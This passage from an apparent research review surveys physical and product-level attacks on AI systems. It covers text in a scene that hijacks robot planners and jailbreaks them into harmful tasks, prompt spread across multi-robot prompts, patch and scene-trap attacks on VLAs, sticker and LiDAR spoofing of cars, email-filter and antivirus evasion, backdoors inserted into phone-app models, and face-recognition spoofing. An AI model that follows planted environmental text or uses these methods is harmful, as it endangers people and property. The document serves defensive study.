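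An attack succeeded here if it produced a wrong description, such as calling a suburban street a library. No robot acted on the description. The scoring counted only responses that followed the sign's text or adopted its claim, whereas a keyword search could also have counted responses that merely reported what the sign said.

### Harmful orders on walls and in commands

A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether text in a robot's surroundings can do this when the user has given no order. They made 3,957 harmful tasks, mostly about breaking objects or hurting people and animals, for 544 scenes in a household simulator. One language model wrote and revised a short text for each task, and another predicted how a robot's planner would respond to it.

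The attack succeeded in 75% of cases on Qwen3-VL-Plus, 59% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32% on DeepSeek-VL2, 30% on GLM-4.5 and 21% on Claude 3.5, with GPT-4o judging whether each response was a success. The researchers designed the texts using a related Qwen model as the surrogate, which may be why the attack worked best on Qwen3-VL-Plus. The 75% is also far higher than the 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B on the sorting table. The models and tasks differ, but the planner here also had no user instruction to weigh against the text on the wall.

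Li and colleagues digitally pasted the text into the simulator's images, and a text-reading program could extract it 91.4% of the time. This may explain why position hardly mattered. The attack succeeded between 74% and 75% of the time whether the text was on the ground, a table, a wall or the camera itself. Li and Chen, who had to place solid objects in a scene, found that position mattered a great deal.

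An attacker who can give a robot commands can misdirect it without placing text or objects in its surroundings. RoboPAIR, developed by Robey and colleagues, uses one language model to write a harmful command, observe the robot's response and revise the command until the robot's model complies. It also keeps the result within the commands that the robot's controller accepts. According to Samarakoon and colleagues, RoboPAIR worked on simulated and real robots. BadRobot, by Zhang and colleagues, likewise adapts jailbreaks to robots that take spoken or written commands.

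When Li and colleagues ran both methods on their own benchmark, RoboPAIR succeeded 63% of the time and BadRobot's three strategies 30%, 34% and 56%. The original teams obtained different rates, and the comparison favours the wall text because the researchers had tuned it on a related model. A simpler and more informative comparison used harmful instructions with no special wording, which succeeded 29% of the time when typed in and 57% when pasted into the picture. The model's safety training seems to have covered typed requests better than words in a scene.

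### One message, several robots

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied LLaMAR, a system that directs several household robots with one language model. At each step, the model receives a single prompt listing what every robot has observed and chooses an action for each robot. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini directed the robots in a simulated kitchen, and the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg.

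LLaMAR can't read signs, so the researchers typed the attacker's text directly into a robot's list of observations. They call their success rates an upper bound because a camera would misread some signs. A single robot completed 20% of the attacker's steps when given a bare instruction and 70% when given a false notice that the objects were contaminated. Longer plans were harder to induce. The average for three wordings fell from 63% for the two breakages to 15% for a four-step sequence that ended with a knife in a closed microwave.

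In tests with two robots, Alice and Bob, text in Alice's observations made Bob carry out some of the actions the attacker wanted in all five runs. Text in Bob's observations never affected Alice. With three robots, text given to the first one in the list spread to each of the other two in three out of five runs, while text given to the last one didn't spread.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reaches Bob's observations. But a language model processes the whole prompt before it produces any action, so that can't be the full explanation. Another possibility is that the model tends to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. When Alice received the text, Bob did most of the breaking and Alice mostly kept to her normal work. In three of those five runs, the team also finished its assigned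 task, so anyone who checked only that the groceries were in the fridge would have seen nothing wrong.

| Experiment | How the text reached the model | What counted as success | Did a robot act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photograph of a printed note | Attacker's item and basket in the plan | No |
| Burbano and colleagues, robot car | Photograph of a printed sign | Attacker's driving command | No |
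| Burbano and colleagues, closed-loop drone landing | Sign in a simulated scene | Landing on the wrong roof | In simulation |
| Li and Chen, real settings | Photograph of a written object | Wrong description of the scene | No |
| Li and colleagues | Text pasted into a simulator's image | Harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o | No |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Text typed into the prompt | Attacker's steps completed | In simulation |

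### Models that output movements

A planner outputs text that other software can inspect before the robot moves. A VLA produces movements directly, so there may be no written plan to check. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, outputs each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs words. An attacker can therefore adapt methods that force a language model to produce a chosen text, and search for a prompt that makes the robot produce a chosen movement. Jones and colleagues did this in 2025. Samarakoon and colleagues describe the result as complete control over the robot's actions, although the attacker must be able to give the robot its instructions.

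To carry out a patch attack, an attacker only needs to place a patch where the robot's camera can see it. The attacker computes the pattern much as for patches beside the road, but adjusts it until the model's predicted movement changes, rather than its label for an object. Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they move, and a recent attack called TRAP uses patches to target that reasoning. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) compare two other patch attacks on VLAs and describe only one as tested on physical robots.

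Patches may transfer between models less well than written words do. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* optimised faint noise over entire images, using the weights of a Qwen model in an image-editing system. The noise produced the attacker's misleading plan in up to 94% of cases on that model, but in at most 14% on InternVL and 1.3% on GPT-4o. This experiment didn't test VLAs or printed patches. A readable note doesn't depend on one model's weights in the same way, and two of the notes on the sorting table worked on all three models.

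### A rearranged room

In *EnvTrap*, the attacker moves objects already in the room by up to half a metre, without adding any text or new objects. For example, a robot asked to clear a desk can normally pick up a book without causing any damage, but if the attacker has rested something heavy on the book, lifting it makes the heavy object fall.

The researchers built 143 scene templates, each with three versions. The robot can do its task without harm in the safe version, but the same action causes an accident in the trap version. The control version looks about as unusual as the trap but is harmless, for instance because the heavy object stands beside the book. The researchers used a simulator to confirm that each trap stayed stable for 30 seconds if the robot did nothing, and five volunteers checked that the scenes looked plausible.

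The researchers tested five action policies, four of them VLAs, and two world models, which also predict what will happen next. The seven models completed the task in 80.0% to 95.7% of safe scenes and triggered the trap in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes. Control scenes led to an accident at most 1.4% of the time, so an unfamiliar layout alone doesn't explain the accidents. Between 82.9% and 90.0% of the models' actions were identical in the safe and trap scenes.

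The researchers also ran three of the VLAs on physical robots, with 420 trials of each version. The robots triggered 82.4% of the traps but completed the task in only 59.0% of the safe scenes, so a robot can evidently cause an accident without being able to complete the task.

### An attack or a gap in competence?

There is a good case that these results show a gap in competence, because the attacker doesn't deceive the model about anything. All the models identified the object they were supposed to handle, and the hazard was in plain view. Ten volunteers who looked at 30 of the scenes judged them correctly about 96% of the time. Someone could put a heavy object on a book by accident, and the robot would cause the same damage.

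Some of the seven kinds of trap are also hard to describe as rearrangements. In two of them the robot puts plastic in a hot pan or a running microwave, and in two others it grips an object too shallowly or carries it too fast. It seems a robot could make these mistakes in a room nobody had tampered with.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the action policies fail to predict the accident, misperceive the scene or execute the movement badly. One of their smaller tests points towards a failure of prediction. When they asked models about 200 pairs of scenes, the models were much more accurate on questions such as which object was supporting another than on questions about what would happen after an action.

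However, a trap scene fits the definition of an adversarial example. Someone arranges the objects because of what the robot will do, and comparison with the control scenes shows that the arrangement causes the accident. Designing a trap also takes little skill. The researchers gave GPT-5 a description of ordinary tasks, objects and layouts, without telling it about their own traps, and used two of the hazards it proposed. Three VLAs triggered them in 101 of 120 trials.

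It therefore seems best to treat this as a gap in competence that an attacker can exploit. The 78.6% to 92.9% range mostly measures how rarely these models adapt to a hazard, rather than how clever an attacker has to be. It also doesn't measure the risk in an ordinary home, which depends on how often dangerous arrangements occur there, by accident or on purpose. The notes on the sorting table didn't exploit such a gap, because a robot that ignored them would have done its job correctly with the abilities it already had.

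## Tests on cars and sensors on sale

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers had built the driving system or could inspect it. A carmaker's system is closed, so a tester, much like an attacker, sees only what the dashboard shows and what the car does.

Tencent's Keen Security Lab ran one of the best-known early tests in 2019, on a Tesla Model S. The team put three small stickers on the road, and the car's Autopilot detected them as a lane line and steered towards the oncoming lane. The attack was physical, but the researchers had first broken into the car's software to learn how it found lanes. Tesla replied that this wasn't a realistic concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. That reply assumes an attentive driver, so it wouldn't apply to a driverless car.

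In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues projected images, which they called phantoms, in front of a Tesla Model X and a driver-assistance device made by Mobileye. The Tesla slowed down for a projected pedestrian, and the Mobileye device reported projected road signs as real. Mobileye said this wasn't a flaw, because its device had detected a picture of a sign and recognized it. Nguyen and colleagues later used a version of this attack, projecting false lane lines in front of small research vehicles.

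These tests showed that such attacks could work on a product, but each covered only one or two products, so they couldn't show how common the weakness was.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads road signs and shows them on the dashboard. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested this feature on four car models from 2023 or 2024. The tests used three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector with stickers: RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (Zhao and colleagues) and FTE (Jia and colleagues). These were the only sign-hiding sticker attacks whose creators had shown them transferring to other detectors in the physical world.

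None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used in the earlier papers. The researchers then designed new stickers using two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, without knowing anything about the models inside the cars.

The researchers used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits and one could read both, which made five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two surrogates gave 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, either before reaching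 a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, every car displayed every sign it could read.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Pairs fooled, YOLOv5 stickers | Pairs fooled, Faster R-CNN stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Those two worked in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the car that could read both signs, but neither type of sticker hid the speed limit sign from that car. The published rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest published rate and had fooled an unnamed car on sale in its creators' own test, but it failed on all four cars here.

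Three runs provide little evidence about any one combination. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. Together, the 84 failed runs are better evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars under these conditions. More runs would have been difficult because the researchers had to circle back and change the stickers by hand. They estimate that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours per car, during which the light would change completely.

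The researchers also agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars. They list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and say that they tested four of them. An outsider therefore can't tell which car was vulnerable or check whether an update has fixed the vulnerability.

The anonymity also makes it harder to tell how widely the results apply. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes the sales of all five brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumes that every model from a brand uses the same system. If Toyota was the untested brand, the figure would fall to about 19%.

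### Cars that remember signs

To find out why so few attacks worked, Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign, which they showed for one or three seconds and then hid. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Their software had stored the sign's type and location, and it cleared them only when the car passed that location. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. But an ordinary object tracker typically keeps an object in memory for three seconds at most.

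A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a sign only once during its approach. Stickers that hide a real sign therefore have to prevent detection for the whole approach, while a pattern that imitates a sign only has to be detected once.

However, memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars. The fourth car had no memory of the sign after 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed, while the car that two attacks fooled had a long memory. The fourth car may have a shorter memory, since the researchers didn't test intervals below 20 seconds. The stickers may also not have transferred to its model. Wang and colleagues present memory only as a possible major factor, and they don't know why one car's stop-sign reader was more vulnerable than the research models.

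### Hiding a sign and faking one

Suppose that a car has m chances to detect and store a sign as it approaches. If an attack succeeds at chance i with probability p_i, and the chances are independent, then

success at hiding = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m

success at faking = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_m)

With ten chances, a hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each one has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. A faking attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each chance also has a 35% chance of failing all ten times, so it has a 65% chance of fooling the car at least once, which makes it nearly twice as likely to work as the hiding attack.

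Most earlier papers averaged an attack's success rate over all frames, which can be very misleading for a car that remembers signs it has detected. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average success rate is 50% whether the goal is to hide a sign or fake one, but on such a car it would hide a sign 0% of the time and fake one 100% of the time.

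They propose two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear:

SysHA = f_1^k × f_2^k × … × f_n^k

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f_1)^k × (1 − f_2)^k × … × (1 − f_n)^k

where k = d / (n·v·t)

Here d is the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time the car needs to store a sign. The car travels v·t metres in that time, so it has d/(v·t) chances. Researchers usually divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure an average success rate f_i for each. The exponent k is the number of chances per stretch. When k is 1, the measures match the simpler formulas above.

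For example, a car that detects a sign from 30 metres, travels at 10 metres per second and needs 0.3 seconds to store a sign has ten chances to do so. At 20 metres per second it has five, so the hiding attack's success rate rises from 35% to 59% and the faking attack's falls from 65% to 41%. At the 5 mph of the rooftop tests, by the paper's formula, the car would have about 45 chances and the hiding attack would succeed less than 1% of the time. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work at ordinary speeds, though higher speeds also blur the image and change what the camera sees.

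The chances aren't independent, because neighbouring frames show the same sign in almost the same light and at almost the same angle. If the result at the first chance determined all the others, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the faking attack 10%. Real cars probably fall between full independence and full dependence. The two attacks that worked on the roof must have fooled the car at nearly every moment of a slow approach, which is easier to explain if success at one moment makes success at the next more likely.

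Wang and colleagues used their measures to reassess the three attacks. They tested printed signs outdoors against research models and calculated results for driving speeds of 25 to 35 mph. When the attacker knew the model, RP2's success rate fell from a per-frame average of 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. FTE's rate fell because the attack worked in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres from the sign. When the attacks were transferred to six other models, the overall rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. This is closer to the 6.67% on the cars, but it only weakly supports the theory because the calculation assumes higher speeds than the rooftop test.

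The same correction reversed the ranking of SIB's two attacks. When the attacker knew the model, hiding appeared about three times as effective as faking on the per-frame average, but with memory taken into account, faking succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. After transfer to other models, faking succeeded 64.2% of the time and hiding 12.4%.

### Faked signs, emergency lights and a test track

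In their tests on cars, Wang and colleagues used only hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues instead tested faked signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector classifies as a stop sign or speed limit sign. An attacker could print such a pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, without touching a real sign.

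The researchers designed the patterns on open models and then tested them on cars from two leading brands. The attack succeeded 97% of the time across two types of sign and several positions. This fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, but the two studies used different patterns and perhaps different cars, so memory may not be the reason. Ma and colleagues also report that the patterns caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time in simulation. The tests on cars measured sign recognition, and a car that displays a false stop sign won't necessarily brake for it.

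Ordinary objects can cause similar errors without any adversarial pattern. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated flashing emergency lights after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They recorded video with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a camera from a second carmaker and five driver-assistance cameras sold separately. In one 30-second recording from the Tesla, open-source detectors identified a car with more than 90% confidence while its emergency lights were off. Once the lights were flashing, confidence repeatedly dropped below 40%, low enough for a driving system to ignore the car. The effect was strongest in the dark.

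An attacker could cause this effect with lights bought online. But the researchers had no access to the detectors that Tesla and the other makers use, so they tested commercial cameras rather than complete products. They can't say whether the effect contributed to the crashes, which investigators blamed mainly on distracted drivers. The US road safety regulator replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that hadn't responded properly to emergency lights. Tesla thanked the researchers but said that its reward programme for reporting security flaws doesn't cover adversarial changes to the environment.

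On a test track, researchers can measure what the car itself does. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature at the Mcity test facility without access to its software. Robotic platforms moved a dummy vehicle across the car's path in a left turn, and a dummy child across a road with no crossing. At 20 mph, the car responded safely in all ten test cases. The tests included no attacks, so they don't show how the car would respond to a faked sign or a projected pedestrian. Researchers could use the same setup to test such attacks, repeating each case with and without the attack to separate its effect from the car's ordinary mistakes.

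### Which LiDARs resisted

Research on false laser pulses long relied on one LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine commercial models and measured how many points an attacker could add or remove on seven of them.

Most of the newer LiDARs fire at slightly irregular intervals, so an attacker can't predict the next pulse. Another newer model, the Hesai XT32, sends pulses in pairs and appears to accept only echoes with the right gap between them, a method called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers.

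On the VLP-16, the researchers could add more than 6,000 points in a shape they chose, such as a car or a person. That is more than enough to imitate a real car nearby, so an attacker with this equipment wouldn't need the sparse arrangements of points used in earlier attacks. But they could fully control the shape only on the VLP-16. The Velodyne VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so its false points came in pairs at the same distance. On the newer sensors, irregular timing or fingerprinting prevented precise control.

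Removing objects was easier because rapid pulses can do it without precise timing. The table shows how well this worked, with the last column giving the share of points removed within the affected part of the view.

| LiDAR | Year | Relevant feature | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 2016 | None | 5,358 | 78.1% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 2017 | Two lasers at once | 8,778 | 72.2% |
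| Intel L515 | 2019 | Irregular timing | About 206,000 | 91.3% |
| Livox Horizon | 2020 | Irregular timing | About 19,200 | 79.9% |
| Robosense Helios 5515 | 2021 | Irregular timing | 4,108 | 24.8% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 2019 | Irregular timing | 28 | 43.8% |
| Hesai XT32 | 2020 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |

The Ouster sensor lost only 28 points, all in a strip less than one degree wide. It uses an unusual wavelength, and the researchers had no laser to match, so this doesn't show that it would resist an attacker with a matching laser. The Helios lost a small share of its points overall because its vertical view is very wide, but in the central area that matters on a road it did no better than most of the others. Only the XT32 clearly resisted the attack because of a protective feature.

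Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then calculated how such attacks would affect object detectors by adding modelled errors to road scenes. Without irregular timing, a false car fooled five detectors in 80% to 100% of cases. With irregular timing, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. The results also depended heavily on training data. One detector design, PointPillars, still reported the false car every time when trained on nuScenes, but only 10% of the time in Apollo's version. The nuScenes version could detect a car from as few as ten points, which also made it easy to fool. In a physical test, rapid pulses hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

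### Spoofing at 60 km/h

In earlier physical tests, the target LiDAR moved at no more than about 5 km/h and was at most 15 metres away. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that could follow a LiDAR on an approaching car. On a private road, a person drove the car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds.

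With a Livox Horizon on the roof of a car travelling at 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time. One second of reaction time would add about 17 metres, so a car that first detected a pedestrian in its lane at 20 metres would probably hit them. Driving faster didn't make the attack less effective.

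The team also got around fingerprinting by using knowledge of when the sensor scans each direction. In stationary tests, the new attack removed 96% of the points from the part of the XT32's view where a person or car would be. It also hid a real car from Apollo's detector at a distance of 12 metres, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. The XT32 had lost only 2.1% of its points in the group's previous study, so its resistance depended on the attacker not adapting to it.

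The attack on the Hesai AT128, another sensor with fingerprinting, had a large effect at 40 to 50 metres but no measurable effect at 20 to 30 metres. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian 100% of the time in the first range, compared with 30% without an attack. In the second range, it missed the pedestrian 50% of the time, compared with 51% without an attack. The researchers blame the attack's weakness at short range on their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's signal.

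They also attacked a small autonomous vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. During the attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it at 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h and stay there until the attack ended. These results show the effect on a complete driving system in a physical vehicle, but the LiDAR was a VLP-32c, which lacks the newer protections, and the software detected obstacles by grouping nearby points rather than with a learned model.

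No test combined high speed, a newer LiDAR and a car that drove itself. Before publishing, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues told several makers of highly automated vehicles about the attack. They acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) continued the work and added a way to detect the attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites evidence that earlier countermeasures to rapid pulses still left LiDAR systems unable to detect pedestrians on the road.

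## Tests on deployed classifiers: face recognition, email filters and antivirus

Email filters, antivirus programs and phone apps have sometimes exposed much more about their models than cars do, such as the model's scores or even the model file. Researchers have used this information to attack the models.

### Scores in email headers

*Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provides code for copying part of Proofpoint's commercial email filter. The filter wrote its model's scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) explains that an outsider could obtain these scores by writing to a nonexistent address at a customer's company. The filter could score the message and pass it on to the company's mail server, which would return it as undeliverable with the scores still attached.

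According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers sent many emails through the system to collect scores. Each message received several scores, so they checked how these correlated and picked one that tracked the filter's judgements about spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, ignoring their order, and then searched this copy offline for words that raised or lowered the score. "Calculation" and "asset" raised it, while "software" and "unsub" lowered it. They used these findings to write malicious emails that got favourable scores from the real filter.

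MITRE ATLAS counts this as a bypass but doesn't give the number of emails or a success rate. Proofpoint replied that the copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam. It added that the vast majority of customers also ran a second spam engine, which adjusted to each recipient in real time. The exercise therefore succeeded against the model, but it is much less clear that the emails would have reached a typical customer's inbox.

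In March 2020, NIST listed the leak in its public database of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint rated it low severity and advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses, which prevents the returned messages. Customers could also remove the score header, which the company said would not make the filter less effective.

Without the scores, an attacker with a mailbox behind the same filter could still see which messages arrived. As with the linear scorer, copying the filter might then take about ten times as many emails. Removing the header also doesn't affect copies that attackers have already trained, though those copies become less accurate as the filter changes.

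Logs can also reveal a classifier's scores. MITRE ATLAS describes an exercise in which researchers turned on detailed logging in Cylance's antivirus program and saw how it scored files and combined its models. They found a second model that could overrule the main one if it judged a file to be safe. This product logic made the main model easier to bypass, because the researchers could get the second model to approve malware by adding attributes of known good files to it.

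### Features computed on the user's machine

An antivirus company may not want to upload every file its customers open, because of privacy law and the amount of data. Instead, the program on the customer's computer can reduce each file to a list of features and send only those to a model in the cloud. In *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021), Kaspersky tested how much this arrangement would help an attacker.

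The team built a network similar to the one in its product and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malware. The features included each file's size, statistics about its sections, and its text strings, which were recorded in a bloom filter, a fixed row of bits in which each string switches on a few positions. An attacker can easily switch on more bits by adding strings to a file, but removing strings could break it. The team therefore only added material and left the original sections unchanged.

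When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, this method hid about 89% of the malware that the network had previously detected. Changing only the strings hid 80%, and changing only the section statistics hid about 73%. The team also averaged the successful sections to get one that an attacker could add to any file, but it hid only 17%, far less than additions tailored to each file.

In the grey-box test, the attacker couldn't see the network but could reverse engineer the half of the product that ran on their own computer. This showed them which features the model used and how to compute them. They could also scan any file to get a label for it. The team collected new files, labelled them this way and used them to train surrogate models with different architectures. Malware altered to fool the surrogates evaded the original network about as often as in the white-box test, and sometimes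 more often, though the search took more steps.

MITRE ATLAS describes the target as one of Kaspersky's own models, but the company's article says it was a simpler network built to resemble the product's model. The team also switched on individual bits in the string features without finding real strings that would produce them, so some of the results describe altered feature lists rather than finished files.

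The network alone detected about 60% of the malware that the full product did. Other parts of the product caught many files that the network missed, and they might catch altered files too. Kaspersky says that fooling the model would not by itself get malware past its products, but it doesn't report testing the altered files against a full product. Two of the defences it tried on the network failed. A third detected half of the altered samples but also flagged about 10% of the unaltered ones. The company also mentions monotonic networks, in which adding material to a file can never make it look safer, so attacks that only add material would not work.

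### Models inside phone apps

Some phone apps include the whole model, so anyone who downloads the app has direct access to it. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) searched 43,507 Android apps and found 116 that contained models built with Google's TensorFlow software. It then tried to add a backdoor to each one, meaning a hidden rule that changes the output when a chosen trigger appears.

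Their tool unpacked the app, extracted the model and added a second, very small network that looked for the trigger. If that network found the trigger, the altered model gave the answer the attacker had chosen. Otherwise it gave its normal answer. The attacker didn't need the original training data, only a public set of images and a few photographs of the trigger. In one demonstration, an altered app read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a no-stopping sign. In another, it identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

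The researchers asked 30 people to photograph triggers in ordinary surroundings. The small network recognised 89.3% of warning icons displayed on a phone but only 58.1% of handwritten letters. It added less than 2 milliseconds of processing time and reduced the accuracy of five standard models by at most 1.4 percentage points, so users would be unlikely to notice it.

The tool altered 54 of the 116 apps without making them crash, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. Checks that stopped a modified app from running caused 34 of the 62 failures, and most of the others occurred because the tool didn't support the file format or type of input. The researchers informed the developers of the affected apps.

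But the attack has two steps, and the researchers carried out only the second in full. An attacker must first get the altered app onto the victim's phone, which MITRE ATLAS classifies as a supply-chain compromise, and then activate the backdoor by putting the trigger in front of the camera. The trigger would have no effect on an ordinary copy of the app. The figure of 54 apps is therefore the number of packages the researchers could modify, and it doesn't show whether they could have distributed them.

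An attacker who extracts a model can also use its weights to design an adversarial patch without modifying the app. Checks that stop a modified app from running don't prevent this, because the attacker only has to read the model.

### An account, an interface and a printed pattern

In an exercise that MITRE ATLAS dates to 2020, MITRE's red team combined several kinds of access to attack a commercial face identification service. The team used a valid account to reach the service's programming interface and sent queries to find out which people the model could identify. It then trained a surrogate model on public data and designed a patch using expectation over transformation. When the team printed the patch and placed it in front of the camera, the service made the misidentification the team wanted.

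Without the account and the interface, the team would have had to guess which identities were available as targets. Only the last step, placing the finished patch, was physical, and someone who had never used the service could have done it. MITRE ATLAS doesn't name the service, cite a public report or give a success rate, so the case shows that this route worked but not how reliably.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) give numbers for a similar test on a commercial face recognition camera. They designed patches using three open face recognition models and displayed them on a phone held near the mouth. Their aim was easier than MITRE's, because the camera only had to fail to recognise an enrolled person. For each method, five volunteers each tried five personal patches five times, for a total of 125 trials.

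The attack succeeded in 48% of trials with one version of the patch and 56% with a smoother version. Three earlier methods succeeded in 24% to 28%. The camera still recognised people when the phone showed a plain black or white screen or a random pattern, so hiding part of the face wasn't enough. The researchers had expected smoothing to matter less on a screen than on paper, but with only five volunteers, the difference between the two versions is too small to show whether they were right. They told the manufacturer about the results.

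### A hundred scores from a face service

Like Proofpoint's headers, the programming interfaces of some face recognition services return a score. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) used these scores to impersonate people on Amazon Rekognition. The attacker needs a way to compare pictures with the victim's enrolled face, but doesn't need a photograph of the victim.

The attack uses 100 face pictures that a surrogate model represents in very different ways. For each picture, Rekognition returns a confidence score for a match with the enrolled person. The attacker uses these scores to estimate where that person's face lies in the surrogate's representation space, and a second model turns that estimate into a picture. The attacker then submits this picture to impersonate that person.

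Amazon recommends a confidence threshold of at least 99 for law enforcement; the default is 80. On a standard set of faces, raising the threshold from 80 to 99 reduced the attack's success rate only from 99.9% to 92.8%. The same change nearly stopped an earlier attack, whose success rate fell from 21.1% to 0.3% when the researchers repeated it with the same number of queries.

Query limits would not help much either. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier, so an attack that makes 100 queries takes five minutes. Other score-based attacks needed at least 4,000 queries, which would take more than three hours.

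Kim and colleagues sent image files directly to the interface and did not attack a live identity check. The generated faces often look nothing like the victim to people, so a human checker could reject them. A bank using the service could also keep the scores on its own server and tell the customer only whether the check had passed. This would hide the scores the attack needs, although Kim and colleagues point out that an insider might still see them.

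*Flux-Guard* (2026) tested altered portraits on two other commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. The services' average confidence that the portraits matched the target person was high, but an average doesn't show how many portraits would pass a check.

### Checks for a live face

Many online identity checks ask the user to move in front of the camera, to stop people from submitting a picture of someone else. An attacker can use software that swaps their face for another in real time and sends the result through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes a similar method for phones, developed by the red team of the identity-checking company iProov. Nothing physical happens in front of the real camera, so the attack is product access rather than sensor injection.

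In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) built a prototype check and tested it in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. It asked for random gestures, such as turning the head or covering the nose, while a detector looked for signs of a face swap. The prototype accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions.

The researchers also tested how well the detector's score alone separated attacks from genuine sessions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 when averaged over their gestures. But against one face-swapping program, covering part of the face gave a worse result than sitting still, 0.840 compared with 0.910. The researchers had set that program to keep hands visible in front of the swapped face, which may explain the drop, though they didn't test it without this setting.

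The attacks were also slower. A gesture typically took 3.1 seconds in a genuine session and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds in an attack, depending on the face-swapping program. These results are encouraging for defenders, but they come from a prototype, and the researchers did not count the sessions they left out because of timeouts. Firc and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers got past commercial checks that also asked for movement.

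### Comparing what leaked

| Test | What the attacker learned from the product | Queries | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
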